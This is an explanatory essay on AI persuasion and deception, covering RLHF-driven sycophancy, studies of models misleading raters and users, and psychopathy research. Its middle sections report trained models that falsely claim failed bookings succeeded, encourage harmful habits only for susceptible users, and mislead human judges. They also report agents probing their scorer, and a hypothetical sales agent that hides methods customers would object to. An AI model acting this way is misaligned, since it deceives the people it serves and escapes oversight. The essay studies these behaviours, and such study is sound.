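Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers. On ten UK policy issues, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters, who included four world champions and had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues. The AI systems also moved opinion 5.9 points more than the canvassers, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more canvassing conversations in their careers.

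The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion. This correlation uses only 13 averages, but it is consistent with the result of limiting the AI's length and speed.

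The researchers can't tell why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might simply look like a strong case. More claims might also raise the chance of including one that matters to a particular listener. Suppose each claim has a 5 percent chance of mattering to her. The chance that at least one does is 46 percent with 12 claims and 85 percent with 37. If this third explanation is right, a chatbot that covers farmland, rents and house prices wouldn't need to know which of them matters to the green-belt opponent it is talking to.

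Attention to the individual didn't clearly help the human persuaders either. In 71 percent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or reflective listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose their own methods, so those who relied on facts may have differed in other ways.

### Getting people to act

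In the same study, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, increased giving by 21.3 percent of the bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 percent of the bonus.

Facts about an issue may be better at changing people's opinions than at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, a conversation with a chatbot increased signing by 19.7 percentage points. The prompt that called for facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine several techniques increased it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly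 among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already sympathized. Someone who only wants signatures may therefore gain more from knowing people's stated values, which show whom to approach, than from knowing how to change their minds.

### When the persuader has to ask

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), tested more directly whether a persuader needs to know what someone values. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders each tried to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The listener might, for example, favour faster AI development and be indifferent to public trust in AI. The researchers designed the game so that a listener who knew too little would choose one of the other two proposals, and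 a listener who knew everything would choose the third. In some games, persuaders could see what the listener knew and valued, and in others they had to find out.

| Listener | o3, values hidden | People, values hidden | o3, values shown | People, values shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program with assigned values | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| A person playing assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
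| A person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the listener was a program, o3 could use the listener's values if it saw them, but it did no better than chance if it had to discover them. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did and revealed about twice as many facts. The program answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. Human listeners volunteered more, and might, for example, ask which proposal was best for the environment. When their values were hidden, o3 asked them less than one question per game on average and still did at least as well as human persuaders.

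The rise from 43 to 94 percent suggests that knowing people's real values can help a great deal. But these percentages come from only 23 and 18 games, and the rise was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. The game also penalized revealing too much, so persuaders couldn't use a large number of facts in place of knowledge of the listener as easily as they can in open conversation.

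### General reasons or human values?

One reading of these experiments is that a persuader needs broad knowledge of what people count as a good reason but gains little from knowing an individual's values. Personalization produced only small gains in the 2025 experiments, which supports this reading. AI systems also outdid human persuaders on all ten issues and in nearly every subgroup of listeners, which would be surprising if different people needed very different arguments.

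On another reading, knowing which considerations move people is already knowledge of their values. A chatbot arguing for houses on the green belt will mention rents and young families because people care about them. It won't mention the average length of street names on new estates, even if what it could say about them is true. We tend to mistake this knowledge of values for knowledge of housing because we share the concerns. The personalization experiments couldn't detect it because the chatbots had it whether or not they received a file on the listener. Those experiments measured how much it helps to know where one person differs from the rest.

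This second reading seems right about the values most people share. Dennett's method also starts with common desires and adds individual ones as needed, and a persuader with room for 37 claims can often succeed by appealing to the common ones. But a chatbot may have learned only that claims about rents tend to persuade, without representing why people want cheaper housing. If long lists of claims persuade mainly because they look like strong cases, a chatbot may need even less knowledge of values. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of claims fixed and varying whether they relate to anything the listener cares about.

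A chatbot can persuade people even when they are wrong about what counts as a good reason. In the 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart. Training a system to persuade therefore rewards it for knowing what people will accept during a conversation. If an invented figure about rents wins someone over, the system has succeeded, even if she would change her mind back after checking the figure. As with feed ranking, the training doesn't reward the system for predicting her idealized values.

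### More than one conversation

Most of this evidence comes from single short conversations between strangers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies in the field used simple one-off tasks, such as rating a single message. The researchers who had tested debaters and canvassers contacted listeners again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would preserve or increase these effects.

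Steering someone for years could require much more knowledge of him. The homeowner may look up the claims he heard, discuss them with neighbours or in an organized deliberation, and stop trusting a chatbot that misled him. He may also sell his house and lose his reason for opposing the plan. A persuader would have to foresee such changes or notice them in time. An AI that talked to him every day might do this by watching how he responded and adjusting, without predicting what he would want in ten years.

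## Models trained on human approval: what a deceiver must know about objections

A persuader who can't convince someone may try to hide information from her instead. A system that hides whatever people would object to apparently has to know what they would object to. One could conclude that deceiving people pushes an AI towards understanding human values, and that the most skilled deceivers would understand them best.

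### The argument from objections

The reasoning behind this conclusion has three steps:

1. To hide what people would object to, a system has to sort its possible plans by whether people would object to them.
2. Some of those plans will be new, so the system can't look up how people reacted last time. To sort them, it has to grasp the reasons behind people's objections.
3. Those reasons are people's values.

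The conclusion is only about what a deceiver must know, since a deceiver can understand people's concerns without sharing them, as con artists do.

Suppose a program sells broadband contracts and has to meet a monthly quota. It tracks what customers think only because a complaint cancels a sale. It can meet the quota in four ways: advertise a discount, add a paid security package to orders without asking the customers, ring the likeliest buyers first, or compare its price with a higher "usual price" that nobody has ever paid.

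Let *n* be the probability that a customer notices what the agent did, and *m* the probability that she minds if she notices. If every customer who notices and minds complains, the probability of a complaint is *n* × *m*. The numbers below are invented.

| Method | Notices (*n*) | Minds if she notices (*m*) | Complains (*n* × *m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise a discount | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Add an unrequested package | 60% | 90% | 54% |
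| Ring the likeliest buyers first | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Invent a "usual price" | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The agent needs only the product of *n* and *m*, which it can learn from a log of complaints without estimating either one. The log is a poor guide to what customers care about. Almost nobody minds the discount, yet it draws twice as many complaints as the invented price, which almost everybody would mind. The complaints about the discount may come from people who paid the full price last month. A complaint rate of 0.9 percent could just as well come from something that 90 percent of customers notice and 1 percent mind.

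The agent also needs only the product to decide what to hide. Suppose it can hide any of these methods in small print, which cuts the chance that a customer notices to a tenth but loses five sales in every hundred. Hiding the security package prevents about 49 complaints per hundred sales, which is well worth the lost sales, but hiding any other method prevents fewer than two.

If nobody would ever notice a harm, *n* is zero, so the product is zero whatever the value of *m*. For example, the agent's software might wear out customers' routers a year early without any customer being able to trace the fault. The agent would then have no reason to find out whether customers would mind. The argument from objections therefore gives no reason to expect a deceiver to know about such harms, although these may be the harms its victims would most want it to understand.

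A system can also hide all of its plans, so that it doesn't need to work out which ones people would object to. Similarly, a firm that deletes every email after thirty days doesn't need to know which ones would embarrass it. Hiding everything works less well for the sales agent, because customers must hear about a discount for it to increase sales, and they may be suspicious of a seller who won't explain anything. It is more practical for a system whose work people seldom look at.

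### Plans that nobody has tried

Suppose that, in the log, customers liked free gifts and complained about the security package. The agent is considering offering a free month of television that turns into a paid contract unless the customer cancels. A rule based on the word "free" would group this plan with the gifts. Many customers will see it as more like the security package, because both leave them paying for something they didn't choose. An agent that has learned this reason will correctly group the plan with the security package.

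A cruder rule, that customers complain when their bill goes up, would have worked here too. But it would miss their objections to having their addresses sold, which leaves the bill unchanged, and it would wrongly predict a complaint from someone who orders a faster connection and is happy to pay more. As with the smoker's purchases, a crude rule can be enough while situations hardly vary.

The reasons people object may not be values. A customer who objects to the television offer may care about making her own choices, but she may also be short of money that month or wrongly believe that such offers are illegal. Like the lottery company, the agent only has to predict what she will do, so it gains little by separating her values from her mistakes.

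The agent learns something closer to her stated values and operative motives than to her idealized values. Even a complete list of her objections would leave out much of what she wants. For example, a host can avoid offending a guest by knowing everything he refuses to eat, without knowing his favourite dish.

### Reward models and raters' errors

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers or say which of two they prefer. Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, so developers use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to score highly on those predictions, much as a social media company ranks posts by predicted clicks. A rater marks an answer down for a fault only if she notices it and minds it, so her ratings reflect the same product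 of noticing and minding as the customers' complaints.

Raters also tended to prefer answers that matched the user's own beliefs, according to an analysis by Sharma and colleagues cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* A model that learns to please such raters becomes *sycophantic*, agreeing with people or flattering them rather than telling the truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in preference data biases the reward model and, in turn, changes how the trained model behaves.

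In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and paid more for correct judgments.

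| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often.

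Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not tell which answers were correct. The model in training received only the start of the passage, which in more than 85 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because human judges work under similar limits.

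The critics then reran one of the two reading set-ups with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the experiment greatly exaggerates the effect of that incentive.

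This dispute helps show when knowing raters' weaknesses is useful to a model. If the model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check, it can only learn to sound right. Once the model could read the passage, being right apparently earned more reward, even though the reward model still scored answers only by what it had learned about people's preferences.

The model received no human ratings in the programming task. Wen and colleagues had observed that students checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests supplied with each problem. Real students then approved its programs more often. The researchers had built their knowledge of how students check programs into the reward, so the model only had to learn about tests. Chandna and colleagues found faults in this experiment too, because the training had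 cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

A system in training has reason to learn about whatever scores it, which may be a person, a reward model or a piece of software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July, the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how their automated scorer worked.

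### Telling users apart

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied models that learn from their users' reactions. The researchers started with a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, retrained the model on these, and repeated the process.

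In one of the four settings, the model tried to book tickets for a user with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give low ratings if the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. A real traveller would mind, but she would only find out at the airport, after she had rated the conversation.

In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about habits such as drinking or gambling. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, but a susceptible minority gave them when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and to advise everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were almost the same as the original model's.

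The model could recognize the susceptible users from notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. To test whether the model needed these descriptions of character, Williams and colleagues removed them. In one version, half of the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for the susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the descriptions of character. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

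A liking for red doesn't show what a person values, so the model could sort users by how they would react without understanding why. Such clear cues are rare outside the laboratory, where a model might have to rely on signs of loneliness or credulity, which are closer to people's motives. But the training rewards the model for using any cue that works, including one unrelated to motives.

In a further version, the two kinds of users began their conversations identically, so the model had to work out which kind it was talking to as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. With equal numbers of each, about four in five of the harmful conversations involved susceptible users. The researchers expect the rates to change with the mix of users, but at these rates, if only 2 percent of users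 had been susceptible, 93 percent of the harmful conversations would have been with people inclined to give the model low ratings. A deceiver with few potential victims therefore has to be much better at telling people apart.

The model may have known more about well-being than it needed. When the researchers let it reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It evidently had some idea of what that meant, probably from its earlier training, although Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced the harm in some settings but left subtler manipulation in others. Filtering discouraged blatant harms, but training could still reward less obvious ones that the filter missed.

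These users were simulated, and the researchers chose how they would react. The results show what a model can learn when users' approval doesn't match what is good for them, but not how often this happens with real people.

### A week of flattery

Real users shaped one model in this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

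OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The company had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

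A user may like one flattering reply and have little reason to suspect it. The flattery is much easier to notice when the chatbot praises every idea she has and her friends report the same. Thumbs-up ratings on single replies contain little information about how people will react to that pattern. OpenAI's account is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

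*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a commercial chatbot whose developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the developers' main reward model, but the developers found them unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. Users often gave a thumbs-up while exchanging thanks and good wishes at the end of a conversation, so the predictions favoured flattery. Users seldom rewarded a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later. Approval rates also differed between romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model could predict approval partly from the type of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality.

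Measured satisfaction and misleading language can also rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. On a marketplace benchmark, where the assistant's position resembles the sales agent's, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured. One of these was *paltering*, creating a false impression with true statements.

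A model can respond to an objection without understanding the reason for it, as long as it recognizes that someone is objecting. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models learn from approval training to treat a person's challenge as evidence that the model's first answer was wrong. Such a model may back down even when the person is mistaken, which looks the same to an observer as correcting a real error.

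People who do notice flattery don't always complain in a way developers can use. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected comments from ChatGPT users, some of whom had stopped conversing with the chatbot and now used it only for practical tasks. Ratings of later conversations would miss these users' objections.

### Keeping a secret for years

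The longer the sales agent has to keep its methods hidden, the more it needs to know what people would mind if they knew about it, and the less it can rely on their not noticing. If a customer has a 1 percent chance each month of learning that the "usual price" was invented, the chance that she has found out is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 percent, after three years and about 70 percent after ten. If a regulator then publishes everything, *n* is 1 and the probability of a complaint is *m*. Trial and error also helps less, because people who uncover a large deception will watch the deceiver or switch it off.

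An inquiry can also change what people object to. Calling the likeliest buyers first seemed harmless to customers who thought of it as ordinary marketing. If an investigator discovered that many of those buyers had recently lost a husband or wife and were agreeing to anything a friendly caller suggested, the same customers might be furious. To foresee this, the agent would have to know that people object to exploiting grief and recognize that its own call list does this. It could not work this out from a crude rule about bills or the word "free".

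This is the strongest version of the argument from objections, and it supports the claim that a long-term deceiver would know what people would object to if they found out more. That knowledge still falls short of knowing their idealized values. The deceiver has to predict how a particular public will react to a particular report, including any unfair accusations in the report and any prejudices it stirs up. The deceiver doesn't need to know what people would conclude after reflection they will never do. If it will finish its work before any inquiry begins, it doesn't need to predict the public's reaction either.

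The models in these experiments learned from rewards given during a conversation or soon after an answer. None had to hide anything from an investigator for months, so the experiments don't show how much a model would learn about people's values if it had to.

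## Psychopaths and con artists: reading people without sharing their concerns

Some people keep secrets for years. A bigamist, for example, has to foresee what each of his wives would mind and what each might notice. Studying human manipulators may therefore reveal something about long deceptions that experiments on AI models can't yet show. Psychopaths are especially interesting because many of them manipulate others while caring little about them, as an instrumental predictor would. If psychopaths understand what other people value, then someone can have this knowledge without the concern that usually goes with it. If they manipulate people successfully without understanding it, then manipulation takes less knowledge than one might think.

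### The words and the music

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or guilt. About 1 percent of people have it, according to *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*. Researchers who study offenders mostly use Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. An assessor interviews the person, reads his records and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of twenty items. As *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* notes, Hare's threshold for a diagnosis is 30 points out of 40, though some researchers set it lower. Studies of students and the general public usually use self-report questionnaires. Someone who scores high on one may be very unlike a diagnosed psychopath, and a habitual liar may not answer accurately.

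The modern idea of psychopathy comes largely from *The Mask of Sanity*, a 1941 book by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. His patients could talk about right and wrong as fluently as anyone, but he thought the distinction didn't matter to them. He compared this to colour blindness. A colour-blind man can learn to say that post boxes are red, and his mistakes may only show when he has to sort unfamiliar jumpers by colour. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) quotes a later description of psychopaths, that they "know the words, but not the music".

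If the comparison with colour blindness is right, psychopaths should give the usual answers about familiar wrongs but make mistakes about new ones. A predictor that had only learned people's moral vocabulary would have the same problem.

### McDowell's outsider

In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to expect mistakes of this kind. His argument is about *thick concepts*, the ideas behind words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", "rude" and "honest". Blomberg (2007) reconstructs the argument in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*.

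"Tactless" is another. It is tactless to give a colleague a diet book for her birthday, to ask a man at his father's funeral how much he will inherit, or to talk about your promotion to a friend who has just lost his job. These acts share no movement or wording. An observer who recorded only what people did and said would struggle to add a fourth example, and might not realize that the diet book is a good present if the colleague asked for it. Someone who knows that people dislike reminders of what embarrasses or grieves them can do both.

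McDowell doubted that an outsider could always predict how a community would apply such a word to new cases without trying to understand what its members care about. Philosophers who agree with him often say that these concepts are *shapeless*, meaning that only the evaluation unites the cases they apply to. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can't be separated has to accept that thick concepts are shapeless.

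The philosopher R. M. Hare disagreed. He imagined a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness but knows which qualities other people call kind. If this person meets someone with very similar qualities, he can predict that people will call her kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes the point in dispute, that there is a descriptive similarity for the hard-bitten person to notice. But Blomberg also doubts McDowell's argument against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and don't describe facts. Blomberg points out that several non-cognitivist theories escape the argument, and that it rests on a contestable intuition about what the outsider could do.

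On the question of how much a predictor must learn, this intuition is a guess about how an experiment would turn out. It seems reasonable for an outsider with a few examples, but less so for one with millions, who might find a pattern too complicated for anyone to state. Many words that don't express evaluations also cover a wide mix of things. People learn to use the word "furnishings", for example, even though lamps, rugs and wardrobes don't look alike.

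McDowell also conceded that someone could predict how people use a word without *sharing* their admiration for what it describes. His outsider fails because he doesn't understand the community's concerns, while Hare's hard-bitten person may understand them very well. So if an instrumental predictor has to predict people's moral judgments in new situations, the argument gives it a reason to understand what they care about, but no reason to care about it too. Psychologists can test whether psychopaths resemble the outsider or the hard-bitten person.

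### Pyjamas and punches

The best-known test comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who set out in the 1970s to show that young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his method. A researcher tells a child about someone who breaks a rule, perhaps by hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school, then asks whether this was wrong, whether it would still be wrong at another school or if the teacher allowed it, and why. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would be wrong anywhere, even with the teacher's permission, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

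James Blair, a British psychologist, gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in 1995. The other offenders drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths didn't. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when they explained their answers. Many philosophers took this as evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality.

Blair's psychopaths tended to say that punching someone and wearing pyjamas would both be wrong whatever the teacher said. This was a strange mistake, because someone who saw no difference between the two might be expected to say that the teacher could permit both. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed because they hoped for release. If they thought strictness would impress the psychologist, they had a reason to condemn everything, whether or not they could see the difference.

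Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test to remove this incentive. They asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort a list of acts into moral and conventional wrongs, and told them in advance that half the acts belonged to each kind. A prisoner who called every act morally wrong would therefore get half the answers wrong. On this test, prisoners' total psychopathy scores were unrelated to how accurately they sorted the acts.

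The philosopher Neil Levy, who has argued that psychopaths lack the knowledge that moral responsibility requires, objects in *Psychopaths and blame* that the new format helped the prisoners find the answers. Intelligence accounted for much of the variation in their scores, which suggests that some of them worked out the answers as they would a puzzle. Prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness, did worse, although total psychopathy scores did not show this.

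Levy also doubts the original test. Boxers can give each other permission to punch, but the rule against punching people is still a moral one. Pinching someone hurts him, yet it is probably less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. If the features that Turiel grouped together can so easily occur separately, then neither passing nor failing the test proves whether someone grasps morality.

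Levy's point about the scaffold is a good one about whether psychopaths draw moral distinctions unprompted, but a weaker one about what they could work out. A prisoner who can sort the acts when asked has at least derivable knowledge of the difference, even if he never thinks about it in daily life. A manipulator can use such knowledge whenever a plan requires it.

### Footbridges and questionnaires

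Another group of studies uses *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone can save several people by harming one. In the most famous pair, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find pulling the switch more acceptable than pushing the man. Some psychologists expected psychopaths to be more willing to push, because they would feel less horror at the idea.

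Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy volunteers in the Netherlands. All three groups approved of harming someone from a distance more often than harming someone by hand, and their answers did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

This conclusion was too strong for a study of 14 psychopaths. With groups of 14 and 35, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Some larger studies found that people with psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and others found no relation.

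Marshall and colleagues combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants in total. The studies included sacrificial dilemmas and questionnaires about moral reasoning. In a typical questionnaire, people decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, then rank considerations by how much they matter to the decision. These considerations range from the risk of punishment to the value of a human life. A positive correlation in the table means people with more psychopathic traits gave more of the answers the researchers counted as unusual or less advanced.

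| What the researchers combined | Number of samples | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Moral reasoning questionnaires | 11 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Published results | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished results | 7 | 0.03 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 is small. If half of the participants had high psychopathy scores and half of all answers counted as unusual, 57 percent of the high scorers and 43 percent of the low scorers would give unusual answers. The true correlation may be lower, since the unpublished results showed almost no relation. However, the gap between published and unpublished results could just about be due to chance. The results also varied widely between samples, so the average may hide real differences between tests or kinds of people.

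Someone who gives an unusual answer may still know what most people think. The researchers counted a willingness to push the man off the footbridge as a sign of a moral deficit, but many utilitarian philosophers would push him too, and they know that most people disapprove.

In a smaller set of studies, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to most moral considerations, with correlations of −0.26 for harm and −0.17 for fairness. They compare these differences to differences in taste. Someone who gives little weight to harm may still know how much weight other people give it.

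### Knowing what other people would say

Testing whether psychopaths know what their neighbours think requires asking them to predict it, but most of these studies asked participants for their own opinions. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an exception in which researchers asked some American participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would find it acceptable. If people with psychopathic traits knew society's standards and merely rejected them, their answers should have been unusual only when they gave their own opinion. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differed partly in their own standards and partly in what they thought society's standards were.

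The participants were online workers, so few of them can have been psychopaths in Cleckley's sense. But this is the only one of these studies that addresses what an instrumental predictor would need to know, and it counts against the slogan that psychopaths know right from wrong and simply don't care. People may also tend to assume that others think as they do. If so, someone who isn't much bothered by harm will underestimate how much it bothers other people.

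In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered a set of moral dilemmas and said whether each action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to call this acceptable. This fits the idea that they knew the moral standard but were more willing to ignore it.

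There is some evidence that psychopaths have a gap in understanding where they lack the feeling in question. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. The study separated physical harm from emotional distress and found that psychopathy did affect judgments about causing distress. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear than other boys did. Someone who is seldom frightened may have trouble seeing what is so bad about frightening people, as we would expect if Stich is right that we understand others by comparing them with ourselves.

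Across these studies, psychopaths can usually tell what counts as wrong in the sort of case used in questionnaires, and nobody has shown that they are broadly unable to understand morality. They may misjudge some things that other people grasp through feeling. Almost all the test situations are also invented, and someone who gives the standard answer about a runaway train might still misjudge how his sister will react when he sells their mother's ring.

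### Taking another view when it pays

A person can also fail to use what he is able to know. Drayton and colleagues (2018) studied this in prisoners, using a task in which a cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on its walls. The participant sometimes has to say how many dots he can see, and sometimes how many the figure can see. Most people are slower to say that they see two dots when one is behind the figure's back than when the figure can see both, which suggests that they register the figure's view without trying to.

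Prisoners with more psychopathic traits showed less of this interference, but they could take the figure's view when the task required it. According to *Visual perspective taking neural processing in forensic cases with high density EEG*, Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopaths represent another person's perspective when it helps them reach a goal and are strikingly able to ignore it when it doesn't. *Thinking about Others' Minds* draws the same contrast for boys with conduct problems and callous traits, who seem to have the basic ability to work out what others are thinking but are less inclined to use it.

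Counting dots is very different from understanding what someone cares about, and the task may partly measure attention. An arrow pointing at one wall might also slow people down, even though an arrow has no viewpoint. Still, the result is a human example of the difference between represented and derivable knowledge. A psychopath who wants to borrow money from a neighbour may think carefully about what she will believe. If he wants nothing from her, he may play loud music at three in the morning without considering that she is asleep.

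This habit can harm a manipulator. The neighbour who lies awake may tell the police about his visitors. He didn't consider her because she had no part in his plan. An instrumental predictor that modelled only the people it already considered relevant could make the same mistake.

### Do manipulators read people unusually well?

In films, the con artist sees through people at a glance. For real manipulators the evidence is much less flattering.

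Psychologists distinguish between understanding what someone feels and feeling something in response. *Dissecting empathy* calls these cognitive perspective-taking and affective resonance. Psychopaths have clear difficulties with affective resonance. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports mixed results on their perspective-taking. In several studies, psychopathic adults or young people with callous traits had no substantial trouble working out what others felt. In two others, they answered as well as everyone else but their brain activity was different, so they may have reached the same answers in a different way. Brook and Kosson (2012) found that criminal psychopaths did worse than other prisoners on a laboratory measure of how accurately people read emotions. Psychopaths may therefore read emotions about as well as other people or somewhat worse, but these studies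 give no sign that they are unusually good at it.

Research on the wider population has found something similar. Personality psychologists group psychopathy with narcissism and Machiavellianism, a cynical readiness to use other people, and call the three the *dark triad*. A meta-analysis by Miao and colleagues (2019) found that people with more psychopathic or Machiavellian traits tended to have lower emotional intelligence, while narcissism had no clear relation to it. However, many tests of emotional intelligence ask people to describe themselves, and some of the questions are about managing feelings, not reading them, so a person could read others well and still score badly.

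Manipulators may be better at the narrower task of choosing whom to exploit. Book and colleagues (2013) showed 47 inmates of a Canadian maximum-security prison short films of people walking and asked how vulnerable each person looked. Inmates with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy were better at picking out those who had been victims before. The study is small, and the skill it measured takes very little understanding. The way a woman walks may help a mugger decide whether to follow her, but he learns nothing from it about what she values. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot used a liking for red as a similar cue for deciding whom to mislead.

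Prison studies leave out the manipulators whom nobody has caught, and these may well be the ones who read people best. But Cleckley's description of psychopaths includes failing to plan ahead and failing to learn from punishment, so many of the prisoners may have ended up there because they were reckless, not because they misread anyone.

### A few levers and a great many targets

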